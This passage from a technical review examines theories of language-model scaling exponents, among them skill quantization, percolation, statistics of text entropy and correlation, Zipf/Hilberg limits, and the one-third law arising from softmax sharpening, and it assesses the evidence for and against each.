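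Later evidence for sudden learning is somewhat better. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average loss. But breakthroughs alone don't show that skill frequencies follow a power law, and the exponent depends on those frequencies.

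### Skills that compete during training

The quantization model assumes that a network learns each skill independently, at a speed proportional to its frequency. This is reasonable for plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with adaptive optimizers. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam, an adaptive optimizer, to train a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, not the ten times that the assumption implies. The network began to improve quickly on the rare task just after it finished learning the common one, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino effect.

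The cause is easiest to see in SignGD, an optimizer that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. At first the common skill has a much larger gradient and determines the direction of nearly every move. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient almost vanishes, and the rare skill determines the direction instead. The steps are as large as before, so the rare skill takes no longer to learn than the common one did.

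In the Domino model, a network learns skills strictly one after another and takes the same time to learn each. The number of skills learned is therefore proportional to the number of training steps, and the exponent for steps is α instead of α/(1+α). In single-pass training, the amount of data used is proportional to the number of steps, so α_D equals α_N. Liu and colleagues point out that this equality agrees better with the corrected Chinchilla fit, though manifold-dimension theories and some spectral theories also predict it.

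The Domino model assumes that each skill is far more common than the next. If skill frequencies follow a power law, this assumption fails for later skills: with α = 0.34, the 100th skill is only 1.3% more common than the 101st. Also, no optimizer can learn a skill that has not appeared in the data, so in a single pass, scaling must eventually follow Hutter's exponent. With large batches, that might happen only after more steps than anyone takes in practice.

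In Liu and colleagues' Geometry model, each skill is a random direction in parameter space, and the network improves at a skill by moving in that direction. If there are more skills than parameters, the directions overlap, and progress on one skill can undo progress on another. In simulations with 1,000 skills, α_N was consistently higher than in the quantization model. When skill frequencies fell as 1/k, which corresponds to α = 0, the Geometry model gave α_N ≈ 0.34, while the quantization and Domino models both predict 0.

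The close match with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 may be a coincidence. The power law held only below about 250 parameters, and the loss dropped abruptly at around 600. The result also depends on the assumption that the kth most common skill, like the kth most common word, has a frequency proportional to 1/k.

The exponents also depended on the optimizer. In the Geometry model, Adam gave a smaller exponent for steps than SignGD. When real networks were trained on the many-task parity data, changing the settings that control how Adam averages past gradients changed their exponents. With the best-performing settings, both exponents tended to lie between α/(1+α) and α. Skill frequencies alone therefore do not determine the exponents, even in a dataset made entirely of separate skills.

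Skills can also depend on one another, which none of these calculations account for. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's single features with data generated by a hidden hierarchy of rules. In the basic version of such data, the learning curve is S-shaped rather than a power law.

### A joint law for limited data

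Developers may run short of new text before they run short of compute. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied models that make many passes over a fixed set of U tokens. They turned the quantization model into a joint law for N and U:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α.

The expression in brackets is inversely proportional to the number of skills learned. When U is unlimited the law gives α_N = α, and when N is unlimited it gives α_D = α/(1+α). A second version, SoftQ, has an extra constant ρ that controls how sharply one limit gives way to the other:

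L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens, and tuned each combination separately. They fitted each law twice, once to all the results and once without the 400-million-token runs, which they used as a test.

| Law | Fitted constants | Error, all runs | Error, held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
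| Usual additive law | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quanta law | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The additive law did badly because larger models gained more from extra data than smaller ones. The quanta law had half the error and used one fewer constant.

This is good evidence that parameters and data interact, but weaker evidence for quanta. The law of Videau and colleagues also includes this interaction, and its average error on 112 high-compute runs held out of the fit was about a quarter of the additive law's. SoftQ is the special case of that law in which α_D = α_N/(1+α_N). Comparing the two on the same runs would test this constraint directly, but Xu and colleagues did not include the more general law in their comparison.

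Their fitted data exponent was 0.125, which implies α = 0.14. The fitted floor was only 0.31, compared with 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla fit, and the amount of data varied only fourfold. With a floor of 1.8, the same fitted curve would have an average slope of about 0.28 over that range. The runs therefore constrain α only weakly.

### Where the skills might come from

The quantization model assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tried to derive that power law from percolation theory, in which physicists fill in a lattice at random and study the connected clusters that form.

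In Brill's model, each site of a d-dimensional lattice is a possible input. A link joins two neighbouring inputs if the same function gives the right answer for both, and p is the fraction of neighbouring pairs that are linked. Brill assumes the format of the data is unrelated to its meaning, and so treats the links as random. Each cluster of linked inputs is a separate subtask.

When p is below a critical value p_c, all the clusters are finite, and a network faces many separate subtasks, much like quanta. Above p_c, one giant cluster dominates, and the problem becomes Sharma and Kaplan's problem of approximating a single function on a manifold. At p_c itself, the derivation for six or more dimensions runs as follows:

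1. The number of clusters of size s falls as s^−5/2.
2. Brill ranks the clusters from largest to smallest and finds that size falls with rank k as k^−2. Learning a cluster removes loss in proportion to its size, so α = 1.
3. Each cluster is a fractal of dimension 4. A network made of linear pieces therefore learns the function on one cluster with an exponent of 4/4 = 1, which is just fast enough for the supply of clusters to begin to set the overall exponent.

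This gives α_N = 1 and α_D = 1/2, both higher than in the corrected Chinchilla fit. Brill interprets the predictions as limits that language models may not have reached. Another explanation, which is a conjecture, is that a network's capacity grows with its width instead of its parameter count, which would lower the predicted α_N to 0.39.

Step 2 appears to rank clusters incorrectly. A cluster's rank k is the number of clusters at least as large, which falls with size s as s^−3/2, so size should fall only as k^−2/3. Brill instead used the share of sites in such clusters, which falls as s^−1/2. With the corrected ranking, α would be −1/3, most of the data would lie in small clusters, and learning the largest clusters first would not produce the predicted power law.

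Brill's simulations agreed with the formulas, but they could not have exposed this problem. They grew each cluster from a starting site, which selects clusters with probability proportional to their size and so builds in the k^−2 ranking. The learner was also a form of nearest-neighbour regression, not a neural network, and was given each point's cluster.

Percolation has the kind of criticality that produces universality classes. Lattice details shift p_c, but the exponents for cluster size depend only on the dimension d, and they are constant from six dimensions upwards. If natural datasets were all close to p_c, and a correct derivation led from clusters to loss, very different datasets would share exponents, which would support the fixed-exponent claim.

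But nothing in the model would bring p close to p_c, as Brill acknowledges. Brill suggests that people select datasets worth learning, which would exclude those far below p_c, where there is little to generalize from, and those far above it, where the single function depends on too many dimensions to learn efficiently. This selection might keep p within a broad middle range, but critical exponents hold over a wide range of cluster sizes only when p is very close to p_c. The assumption that links are random is also doubtful, since meaning in language is highly organized.

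*Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) reports a loosely parallel result. With the same architecture and training method, the usual loss law described networks trained on data from a system of Rydberg atoms (atoms in highly excited states) near its critical point, but it did not hold in general for data from that system. The parallel is loose because the criticality involves correlations between atoms, not clusters of subtasks. The experiment tested the form of the law and did not show that its exponents are universal.

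The quantization model explains how a power law in skill frequencies would produce one in the loss, and it predicts a relation between two exponents. But without a working derivation of α, it mostly replaces an unexplained exponent in the loss with one in the data, and researchers still have to infer α from the loss curve. They cannot derive it from word frequencies, which fall roughly as 1/k and would therefore put α and both predicted exponents close to zero. To test the model independently, researchers would estimate from the text how often a particular skill helps with prediction, then forecast the scale at which models acquire it. Michaud and colleagues suggest such forecasts, but making them would require a much better way of identifying skills than grouping gradients.

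## Exponents predicted from the statistics of language

The skills theory depends on how often each skill is useful, which nobody can yet measure from text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two measurable quantities: how much extra context helps to predict the next token, and how strongly tokens at a given distance are correlated. Each falls roughly as a power law, and the two exponents together give α_D without fitting anything to the loss curve. The theory covers only data scaling, and assumes that the model is large enough and trained for long enough that neither size nor compute limits the loss.

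### Entropy and correlation

Suppose an ideal predictor sees the previous n tokens and nothing else. Its average loss on the next token is the conditional entropy H_n, which no model with the same context can beat. H_n never rises as n grows, because a predictor can always ignore the extra tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ,

where H_∞ is the entropy that remains however long the context is. If γ is 0.325, doubling the context removes 20% of the entropy above H_∞.

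This is a form of Hilberg's hypothesis. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. He thought the entropy levelled off after about 100 letters, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). Hilberg argued in 1990 that the same data fitted a steady decline as n^−1/2, possibly to zero.

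For the second quantity, take every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Count how often one follows the other at a distance of exactly n, and subtract the frequency expected if the two were independent. The results form a table, C(n), and its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern in it. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this strength falls as n^−β. (This β and γ have nothing to do with the critical exponents of magnets.)

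### From correlations to the loss

The derivation has four steps.

1. In a sample of D tokens, the entries of C(n) have random errors of about D^−1/2. A correlation at distance n therefore stands out from the noise only if n^−β is larger than about D^−1/2.
2. The greatest distance at which correlations stand out is n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues take n* to be the longest context that the model can put to use.
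3. If the model predicts almost as well as anything could from those n* tokens, its loss is about H_n*, so its reducible loss is proportional to n*^−γ.
4. Substituting for n* gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)), so **α_D = γ/(2β)**.

With γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much data. Halving the reducible loss takes 8.4 times the context, and therefore about 42 times the data.

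Step 3 assumes that the model quickly learns to use all the available context. Let δ be the exponent with which the model's errors fall within the usable context. The overall exponent is then the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). If δ is smaller, the network's design and training determine the exponent, rather than the statistics of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ for contexts of up to 12 tokens in one set of models, and every estimate was above γ/(2β).

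Step 2 is the bolder assumption. Much of what earlier text contributes to a prediction depends on combinations of words, and it isn't obvious that a model can learn to use these combinations as soon as correlations between single pairs become detectable. The assumption comes from artificial languages where pair correlations are enough to reveal the whole hidden structure. Some support for a link between data and context comes from *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which concludes from a different theory that the size of the training set determines an optimal context length.

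### Stories and encyclopedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style transformers with about 98 million parameters on samples of different sizes, tuning the settings for each sample, and checked whether larger models did better. On TinyStories they also trained transformers modelled on Meta's LLaMA.

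They could get β by counting token pairs directly, but counting wouldn't work for γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n. Instead, they used the models with the most training data and measured the loss when predicting a token from exactly n earlier tokens. This loss can't be lower than H_n, and for small n it had almost stopped falling as they added data. The curves agreed across several architectures, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and also agreed with a method based on counting matching passages, which is good evidence that γ depends mostly on the text rather than the model.

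| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured slope, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured slope, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured slope, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the lowest loss reached at each dataset size, starting from the smallest.

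The predictions are close, and none of the earlier theories has predicted a language model's exponent this well from measurements of its training text. Models of the same kind also have different measured slopes on the two datasets, which counts against the fixed-exponent claim over this range. But there are only two datasets, and the WikiText prediction has a wide margin of error. Its γ comes from three points, and its β from the first 32 tokens of distance, beyond which the correlations follow a different power law.

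The TinyStories slope also drifts downwards as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail when the usable context approaches the longest context the model accepts. This probably doesn't fully explain the drift, because the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens and some of the models accepted 512.

Another possible cause is that the fits for γ and for the measured slope both use the total loss, while the theory concerns only the loss above the floor, H_∞. As with Kaplan's exponents, including the floor makes a slope too shallow, increasingly so as the loss approaches it. This affects γ and the learning curve in much the same way, so the formula could still hold with larger exponents. If a quarter of the total loss on TinyStories were irreducible, γ would be about 0.43 and α_D about 0.25.

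### Collapse of the n-gram losses

The theory also makes a prediction for each context length. The n-gram loss L_n is the model's loss on tokens that have exactly n tokens before them. Plotting L_n against D gives a separate curve for each n. Longer contexts eventually give lower losses, but they need more data before they start to help. If the theory is right and H_∞ is negligible, plotting n^γ·L_n against D/n^(2β) should make all the curves coincide.

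For the GPT-2-style models, they do collapse on both datasets. On TinyStories, the match became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its measured range of 0.82 to 0.94, or γ outside 0.31 to 0.34. This sensitivity to the exponents makes the test more demanding than the collapse that Qiu and colleagues found across model sizes, which would occur whatever the exponents were. However, part of the agreement is guaranteed, because γ comes from the same n-gram losses at the largest D, so the vertical rescaling must work there for small n. The horizontal rescaling is the independent test, because β comes from counting tokens.

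The LLaMA-style models at least partly fail that test. Their curves collapse best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. Cagnetta and colleagues note that the slope of the overall loss is still compatible with 0.185 and leave the discrepancy for later work. But a β of 0.65 in the formula would give an α_D of 0.25. The collapse and the slope therefore imply different values of β for the same models, although β should depend only on the text. Either the collapse is less sensitive to β than it appears, or the data needed to use distant tokens also depends on architecture.

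### One class of architectures, many exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad range of deep architectures forms a universality class. All its members would have the same α_D on a given dataset, though their coefficients might differ greatly, and the shared α_D would change with the dataset. This version of the data-dependent claim is unusually definite because Cagnetta and colleagues specify which two properties of the data matter and how those properties combine.

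The theory also gives a condition for membership in the class. A change of architecture is irrelevant, in the physicist's sense, as long as δ stays above γ/(2β). Kernel methods and shallow networks probably fall outside the class, because the data they need to learn even simple artificial grammars grows too fast with the length of the context. Deep transformers appear to belong. Cagnetta and colleagues think that state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token, might belong too, and perhaps even convolutional networks. They tested the learning curves only on transformers, so this is a conjecture. The theory also doesn't predict δ for a new architecture, so someone has to train the network to find out whether it belongs.

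### Hierarchical toy languages

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025), provides a counterexample to the idea that all deep networks share an exponent. It uses an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. A hidden symbol at the top of a tree expands into s symbols, each of those expands into s more, and so on for L levels, so a sentence has s^L tokens. Each level has v possible symbols, each of which can expand in m equally likely ways. No two symbols share an expansion, so a reader who knows the rules can work out the hidden tree from the sentence. The network has to predict the last token from all the others.

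Distant tokens are related only through symbols high in the tree, and their correlation shrinks by a factor of m with each level. To detect it above sampling noise, a learner that compares the last token with groups of visible tokens needs about m² times as much data for each further level. Each level it learns multiplies the remaining reducible loss by f = m/v^(s−1). The exponent is therefore

α_D = log(1/f)/(2 log m),

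which is what γ/(2β) gives for this language. With s = 2, v = 16 and m = 4, f is 1/4 and α_D is 1/2. Transformers followed the formula for several choices of v and m. Replacing the Adam optimizer with plain gradient descent delayed their progress by a constant factor but left the slope alone.

Convolutional networks learned faster, with twice the exponent. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the sentence, so once it learns which groups of tokens near the end stand for the same hidden symbol, it can recognize those groups everywhere. It can then use correlations between the last token and hidden symbols, which are stronger than those between the last token and visible tokens. Each further level takes only m times as much data, which removes the 2 from the denominator and gives an exponent of 1 in the example.

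To check this explanation, the researchers trained networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position. These networks matched the convolutional networks for the first two drops in the loss, then improved more slowly, with a loss curve shaped like a transformer's from that point on. Weight sharing was therefore the main cause of the higher exponent.

The result shows that the detection threshold in step 1 of the derivation limits only learners that rely on correlations between visible tokens. A network with the right built-in structure can do better. In the language of universality, weight sharing is a relevant perturbation and the choice between Adam and gradient descent is an irrelevant one. However, the convolutional networks had an advantage because their layers matched the grammar's tree exactly, and English sentences do not all have the same tree. Cagnetta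 and colleagues accept that this advantage may not carry over to natural language, but they take the result as a hint that some undiscovered architecture could have a larger exponent there too.

### Longer contexts and larger datasets

In the tests on real text, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. With β = 0.88, a dataset 10,000 times larger would extend a usable context of 30 tokens to about 5,600, if both power laws hold that far. The small models in these tests also made many passes over their data, usually 8 to 20, whereas large models normally make only a few.

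The entropy law seems to hold over long distances in ordinary prose. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) measured how much each doubling of the context improved the predictions of four large language models on 500 books and 500 scientific documents, using up to 131,008 tokens of each. The gain fell as a power law over three orders of magnitude, with exponents of 0.27 to 0.36 for books and 0.31 to 0.38 for science. These exponents correspond to γ and don't depend on a fitted floor, because H_∞ cancels out of each gain. They are close to the values for TinyStories and WikiText, which makes it less likely that the missing floor distorts γ badly.

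These exponents depend on the model as well as the text. On the same books, the exponent was 0.29 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.36 for the one with 70 billion. Computer code and formal mathematical proofs did not follow a single power law. In code, the gain from doubling the context stayed level up to about a thousand characters and then declined, so the formula has no single γ to use. Even for ordinary language, the power law is not certain. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) reports that some measures of entropy are compatible with a power of the logarithm of length instead.

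The correlation law is more doubtful at long range. Scheibner and colleagues measured the mutual information between characters in C4, a large collection of web pages. At large distances it fell only as the −0.12 power of the distance. Mutual information varies roughly as the square of a weak correlation, so β would be about 0.06. If tokens behave like characters, a model would need hardly any more data to detect correlations at 1,000 tokens than at 100. With γ = 0.3, the formula would give an α_D of 2.5, far higher than any language model's. The speed of learning within the usable context, δ, would then set the exponent, and the theory could no longer predict it. Characters are a crude substitute for tokens, and such persistent correlations may only reflect each web page's own topic and style. Still, applying the formula to large models would first require measuring β for tokens at these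 distances.

Results from a larger model support the broad mechanism. Scheibner and colleagues followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training and found that its loss with short contexts soon approached its final value, while its loss with long contexts kept improving much more slowly, as expected if a model gradually learns to use more distant text.

The predicted exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are still far below the 0.37 of the corrected Chinchilla fit. Part of the gap could come from the floor, and part from differences in the text. Liu and Gore (2026) suggest in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the theory describes only the early stage of training.

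### From Zipf's law to a limit on the exponent

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, also connects the loss to Hilberg's hypothesis, but starts from word frequencies and needs no assumption about how correlations decay. The argument links four power laws through one number, β_H, which lies between 0 and 1.

1. **Zipf's law.** The kth most common word has a frequency proportional to k^(−1/β_H).
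2. **Heaps' law.** The number of different words in a text of t tokens then grows as t^β_H.
3. **Hilberg's hypothesis.** If each new item brings some information that a reader could not have guessed, the total entropy of the text contains a part that grows as t^β_H, in addition to the usual part proportional to t.
4. **Neural scaling.** The extra entropy per token therefore falls as t^−(1−β_H). A model trained on D tokens can't know what those tokens don't contain, so its reducible loss can't fall faster than D^−(1−β_H).

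The result is an upper limit on each exponent:

α_D ≤ 1 − β_H and α_N ≤ (1 − β_H)/β_H.

Dębowski proves step 3 only for an idealized source called a Santa Fe process. Each token consists of an item and a random bit that stays the same whenever that item recurs. If the items appear independently, the limits become equalities. Hutter's and Michaud's models are of this kind, and the equalities are the quantization model's exponents in another notation.

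For a text that follows Hilberg's hypothesis, γ equals 1 − β_H, so Dębowski's first limit is α_D ≤ γ. The formula γ/(2β) satisfies this limit whenever β is at least 1/2, as it is in both datasets that Cagnetta and colleagues tested. With a β of 0.06, the value suggested by distant characters in C4, the formula would exceed the limit, which is another reason not to trust it there.

The limit is hard to estimate reliably. Dębowski cites an estimate of β_H ≈ 0.8 from text-compression experiments, which is stable across very different languages. It would cap α_D at 0.2 and α_N at 0.25, well below the corrected Chinchilla exponents of 0.37 and 0.35. Lufkin and colleagues measured how well one passage predicts the next and obtained values of β_H between 0.56 and 0.66, which would raise the cap on α_D to at least 0.34. But their models had already learned many words and facts in training, so the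 measurement covers only what a document adds to that knowledge. Dębowski's theorem concerns everything the training text contains, and nobody has measured that β_H for a modern training set.

Dębowski's limit on α_N depends on how much information the parameters hold, and the number of parameters is an imperfect measure of that. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derive a full scaling curve for model width from Zipf's law in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, and it closely matches their experiments on WikiText2 and OpenWebText. Their model predicts each token from only the previous one, using fixed random embeddings, so its exponent does not depend on the long-range structure that γ and β_H describe.

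## A one-third exponent from learning sharply peaked predictions

Most of the theories above trace the exponent to a power law somewhere in the data. In 2026 several groups of physicists proposed that it can come from softmax, the function language models use to turn numbers into probabilities, even without such a power law. In their account, loss falls as a power law in training time, with an exponent of one-third for almost any text. This is a form of the fixed-exponent claim, and it comes with a derivation and a short list of the details that should matter.

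### Softmax and the cost of certainty

For each token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a number called a logit. Softmax converts the logits y into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j).

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between logits matter. With two possible tokens, a gap of 4.6 gives the likelier one a probability of 99%, a gap of 6.9 gives it 99.9%, and no finite gap gives it 100%. A model that should be nearly certain therefore has to keep widening the gap. It also learns more and more slowly, because the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token.

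*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in a single-layer network. A student learns to match the probabilities of a fixed teacher of the same shape. Let s be the student's logit scale (the standard deviation of its logits) and s* the teacher's. Suppose the student's parameters already point in the same direction as the teacher's. The student then ranks the tokens correctly, but its predictions are not peaked enough, and only s is left to learn.

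1. For each input, let g be the gap between the two highest logits, measured in units of s. If s·g is much larger than 1, the student is already confident and its loss is exponentially small. Only inputs with g below about 1/s still matter.
2. If some inputs are close to a tie, the share with g below 1/s is proportional to 1/s. Each of them adds a loss of order one, so L ∝ 1/s.
3. Gradient descent raises s at a rate proportional to −dL/ds, which is proportional to 1/s².
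4. Then s² ds ∝ dt, so s³ ∝ t. The logit scale grows as t^(1/3), and the loss falls as **t^(−1/3)**.

The data enter only through the density of near ties, which changes the coefficient but not the exponent. (Liu and colleagues reach the result by treating 1/s as a temperature and expanding the free energy around absolute zero.)

The power law holds only over a limited range of s. For normally distributed logits, s must be well above √(2 ln n), where n is the number of tokens, and well below s*. As s approaches s*, the loss starts to converge exponentially. If the targets are flat (s* is small), there is no power law at any stage. The loss is then about ½(s − s*)², so the gradient is proportional to s − s* and s converges to s* exponentially.

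### From the toy model to Pythia

In the experiments, the student had 32 inputs and 128 outputs, and s* ranged from about 0.6 to 600. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the targets were flat and as a power law when they were sharp. The power-law exponent settled at a constant as s* increased. At the best learning rate, the loss exponent was close to 1/3, and the logit scale grew with an exponent of 0.38.

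A direct numerical check of steps 2 and 3 at s* = 100 gave exponents of 1.15 and 2.26, compared with 1 and 2 in the theory. The two errors largely cancel in the loss exponent, which becomes 1.15/3.26, or about 0.35, close to the theoretical 1/3.

With weight decay, the logits almost stopped growing in some runs, yet the loss still fell with an exponent of 1/3. The student must have been improving by rotating towards the teacher, but the derivation assumes this doesn't happen. Liu and colleagues suggest that gradients vanish in the same way in every direction, but they have no solution for this case.

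They then evaluated checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on two million tokens of web text. They measured training time by τ, the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and fitted each model's loss with a power law in τ plus a constant. All the exponents were close to 1/3, and the curves for different sizes nearly coincided once they subtracted the constants. OLMo models behaved similarly. Michaud and colleagues, who fitted no constant, had found far smaller exponents for Pythia's training.

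The result depends heavily on the fitted constant. In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) reproduced the Pythia exponents, but found that moving either end of the fitted range by one checkpoint could change them by much more than the statistical error of the fit. The exponents are compatible with 1/3 but do not establish that value.

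It is also unclear whether the output layer of a language model is in the right window. Liu and colleagues took Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 as an upper limit on the average entropy of the next token. Normally distributed logits with that entropy have a scale of s* = 6.87. This is above the window's lower edge of about 4.55, so the predictions count as peaked, but the scale can grow only 1.5-fold from that edge to s*, which takes about 3.4 times as much training. Real text mixes near-certain tokens with open-ended ones, so the average may understate how sharp many predictions have to be. Even so, a 1.5-fold range leaves little room for a long power law. In Pythia, the output logits grew with an exponent near 1/3 for a while and then stopped growing, although the loss kept falling.

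### Boundary layers and gradient noise

Liu and colleagues' derivation assumes that the student differs from its teacher only in scale. Such a student never ranks a wrong answer first, so the derivation can't predict the error rate. Kühn and colleagues worked out how the student's direction improves as well as its scale. In their model, the inputs are normally distributed in a very large number of dimensions, the teacher's labels are completely certain, and the student takes noisy gradient steps on fresh examples. They describe the student's progress by its overlap with the teacher, m, and the variance of the part of its logits that is unrelated to the teacher, v.

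A decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the teacher's two highest scores tie. Away from the boundaries, the student is confident and correct, so it learns only from inputs within about 1/m of a boundary. These make up a fraction of about 1/m of all inputs, and each increases m in proportion to its distance from the boundary, which is also about 1/m. The overlap m therefore grows at a rate proportional to 1/m², as s did before, which gives m ∝ t^(1/3).

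The loss and the error rate then follow:

loss ∝ (π²/6 + v)/m, error rate ∝ √v/m.

At a fixed learning rate, gradient noise (the random differences between batches) keeps v from vanishing. Instead, v settles at roughly 0.19 times the ratio of learning rate to batch size, when that ratio is small. Both the loss and the error rate then fall as t^(−1/3). Without the noise, v would go to zero and the loss would still fall as t^(−1/3), but the error rate would fall faster than any power of t.

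Learning-rate decay makes the error and loss exponents differ. If the learning rate falls as t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the error exponent rises to (2 + γ)/6 and the loss exponent drops to (1 − γ)/3. With γ = 1/2, they are 0.42 and 0.17. In this case τ grows only as t^(1/2), so the loss exponent measured in τ is still 1/3.

Simulations with 3 to 100 classes matched both the predicted exponents and the predicted coefficients. Results on real data were mixed. A small network trained on handwritten digits gave exponents compatible with 1/3 for both loss and error. Kühn and colleagues also trained a single layer on features from a pretrained image model. The power law appeared when an artificial teacher supplied the labels, but with the real labels the error reached a floor too early for a clean test. For Pythia, they fitted how often the model's top choice was wrong. The exponent was compatible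 with 1/3 for the 12-billion-parameter model and slightly higher for two smaller ones, though their measure of time is only heuristic for models trained with Adam.

They also calculated what happens when the data consists of many separate subtasks, with the kth most common having a frequency proportional to k^(−ν). Each subtask follows the one-third law once the student has seen enough examples of it, but the student has not yet seen any examples of the rarest subtasks. The total error falls with an exponent of 1/3 or 1 − 1/ν, whichever is smaller. With ν = 1.34, the value that Hoffmann's α_N would imply under the quantization model, the exponent is 0.25, so the total error does not follow the one-third law.

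When a student has room for only the most common subtasks, its error instead approaches a floor. The part above the floor falls as t^(−1/3) once the student is well into learning every subtask it can hold. The softmax mechanism and the quantization model can therefore both be right, with the slower of the two setting the measured exponent. But whether the exponent is fixed then depends on the data and the size of the model.

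### Softmax inside attention

Transformers also use softmax in every attention head, the component that determines which earlier tokens to draw on. A head computes a logit for each earlier token, and softmax converts these logits into weights that add up to one. To pick out a single name from a long passage, a head must produce sharply peaked weights.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, built a toy model with two softmax functions. A gate chooses among eight internal transformations, and a head then chooses among 128 outputs. They varied how sharp each softmax had to become, from 1 to 1,000. The loss fell with an exponent of 1/3 whenever at least one softmax had to be sharp, and could fall much faster when neither did. When only the gate had to be sharp, the head finished learning while the gate's logits kept growing as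 t^(1/3).

They argue that a softmax in the middle of a network should have the same effect as one at the end, even though no cross-entropy acts on it directly, because step 2 of the derivation barely depends on the loss function. The share of inputs in doubt is proportional to 1/s, and each of them adds only a limited amount to any loss that has a bounded gradient and is zero only for a perfect match. Squared error therefore also gives L ∝ 1/s.

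In Pythia-12B, many attention heads in the later layers had sharply peaked weights, some much more so than the output layer. Late in training, the logits of some of these heads were still growing with an exponent near 1/3 after the output layer's logits had stopped growing. This makes attention a better candidate than the output layer for the source of the power law.

To test the idea, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to reproduce the logits of an already trained copy, using squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The output logits soon stopped growing, but some attention logits kept growing at roughly the predicted rate, and the last part of the loss curve fit a power law with exponent 1/3 plus a fitted constant. The output softmax therefore cannot be the only cause of the exponent. The evidence about attention is less conclusive, because the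 experiment used one small model and did not change its attention.

The three derivations rest on different assumptions:

| | Liu and colleagues | Kühn and colleagues | Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Sharply peaked | Completely certain | Sharply peaked in at least one softmax |
| Training | Gradient descent without noise | Noisy gradient descent on fresh examples | Gradient descent without noise |
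| Student's direction | Assumed correct | Derived | Assumed correct |
| Inputs | Any with some near ties | Normally distributed, many dimensions | Any with some near ties |
| One-third law for | Loss | Loss and error rate | Any well-behaved loss |

All three require near ties and logits that are free to grow.

### Two parts of the loss

These derivations use plain gradient descent, not Adam or Muon, a newer optimizer that some developers use. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, trained a single softmax layer with seven optimizers on labels with no uncertainty. They split the loss into two parts. The radial part is the loss that would remain if the student kept its logit scale but pointed exactly in the teacher's direction. The tangential part is the rest, which comes from the student's direction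 being slightly wrong. Each part fell as a power of training time, with exponents α_r and α_t that did not depend on the learning rate or batch size.

| Optimizer and training steps | α_r | α_t | 2α_r + α_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (plain gradient descent on batches), 1,000–10,000 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| Adam, 1,000–10,000 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Adam, 30,000–100,000 | 0.415 | 0.154 | 0.98 |
| Muon, 30,000–100,000 | 0.421 | 0.118 | 0.96 |

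With SGD, the two exponents are nearly equal and the total loss follows a single power law. With Adam, the radial part falls faster than with SGD and the tangential part much more slowly, so the slope of the total loss changes during training. The longer runs show that Adam's exponents had not settled in the shorter ones, but 2α_r + α_t stays within 4% of 1 in every row.

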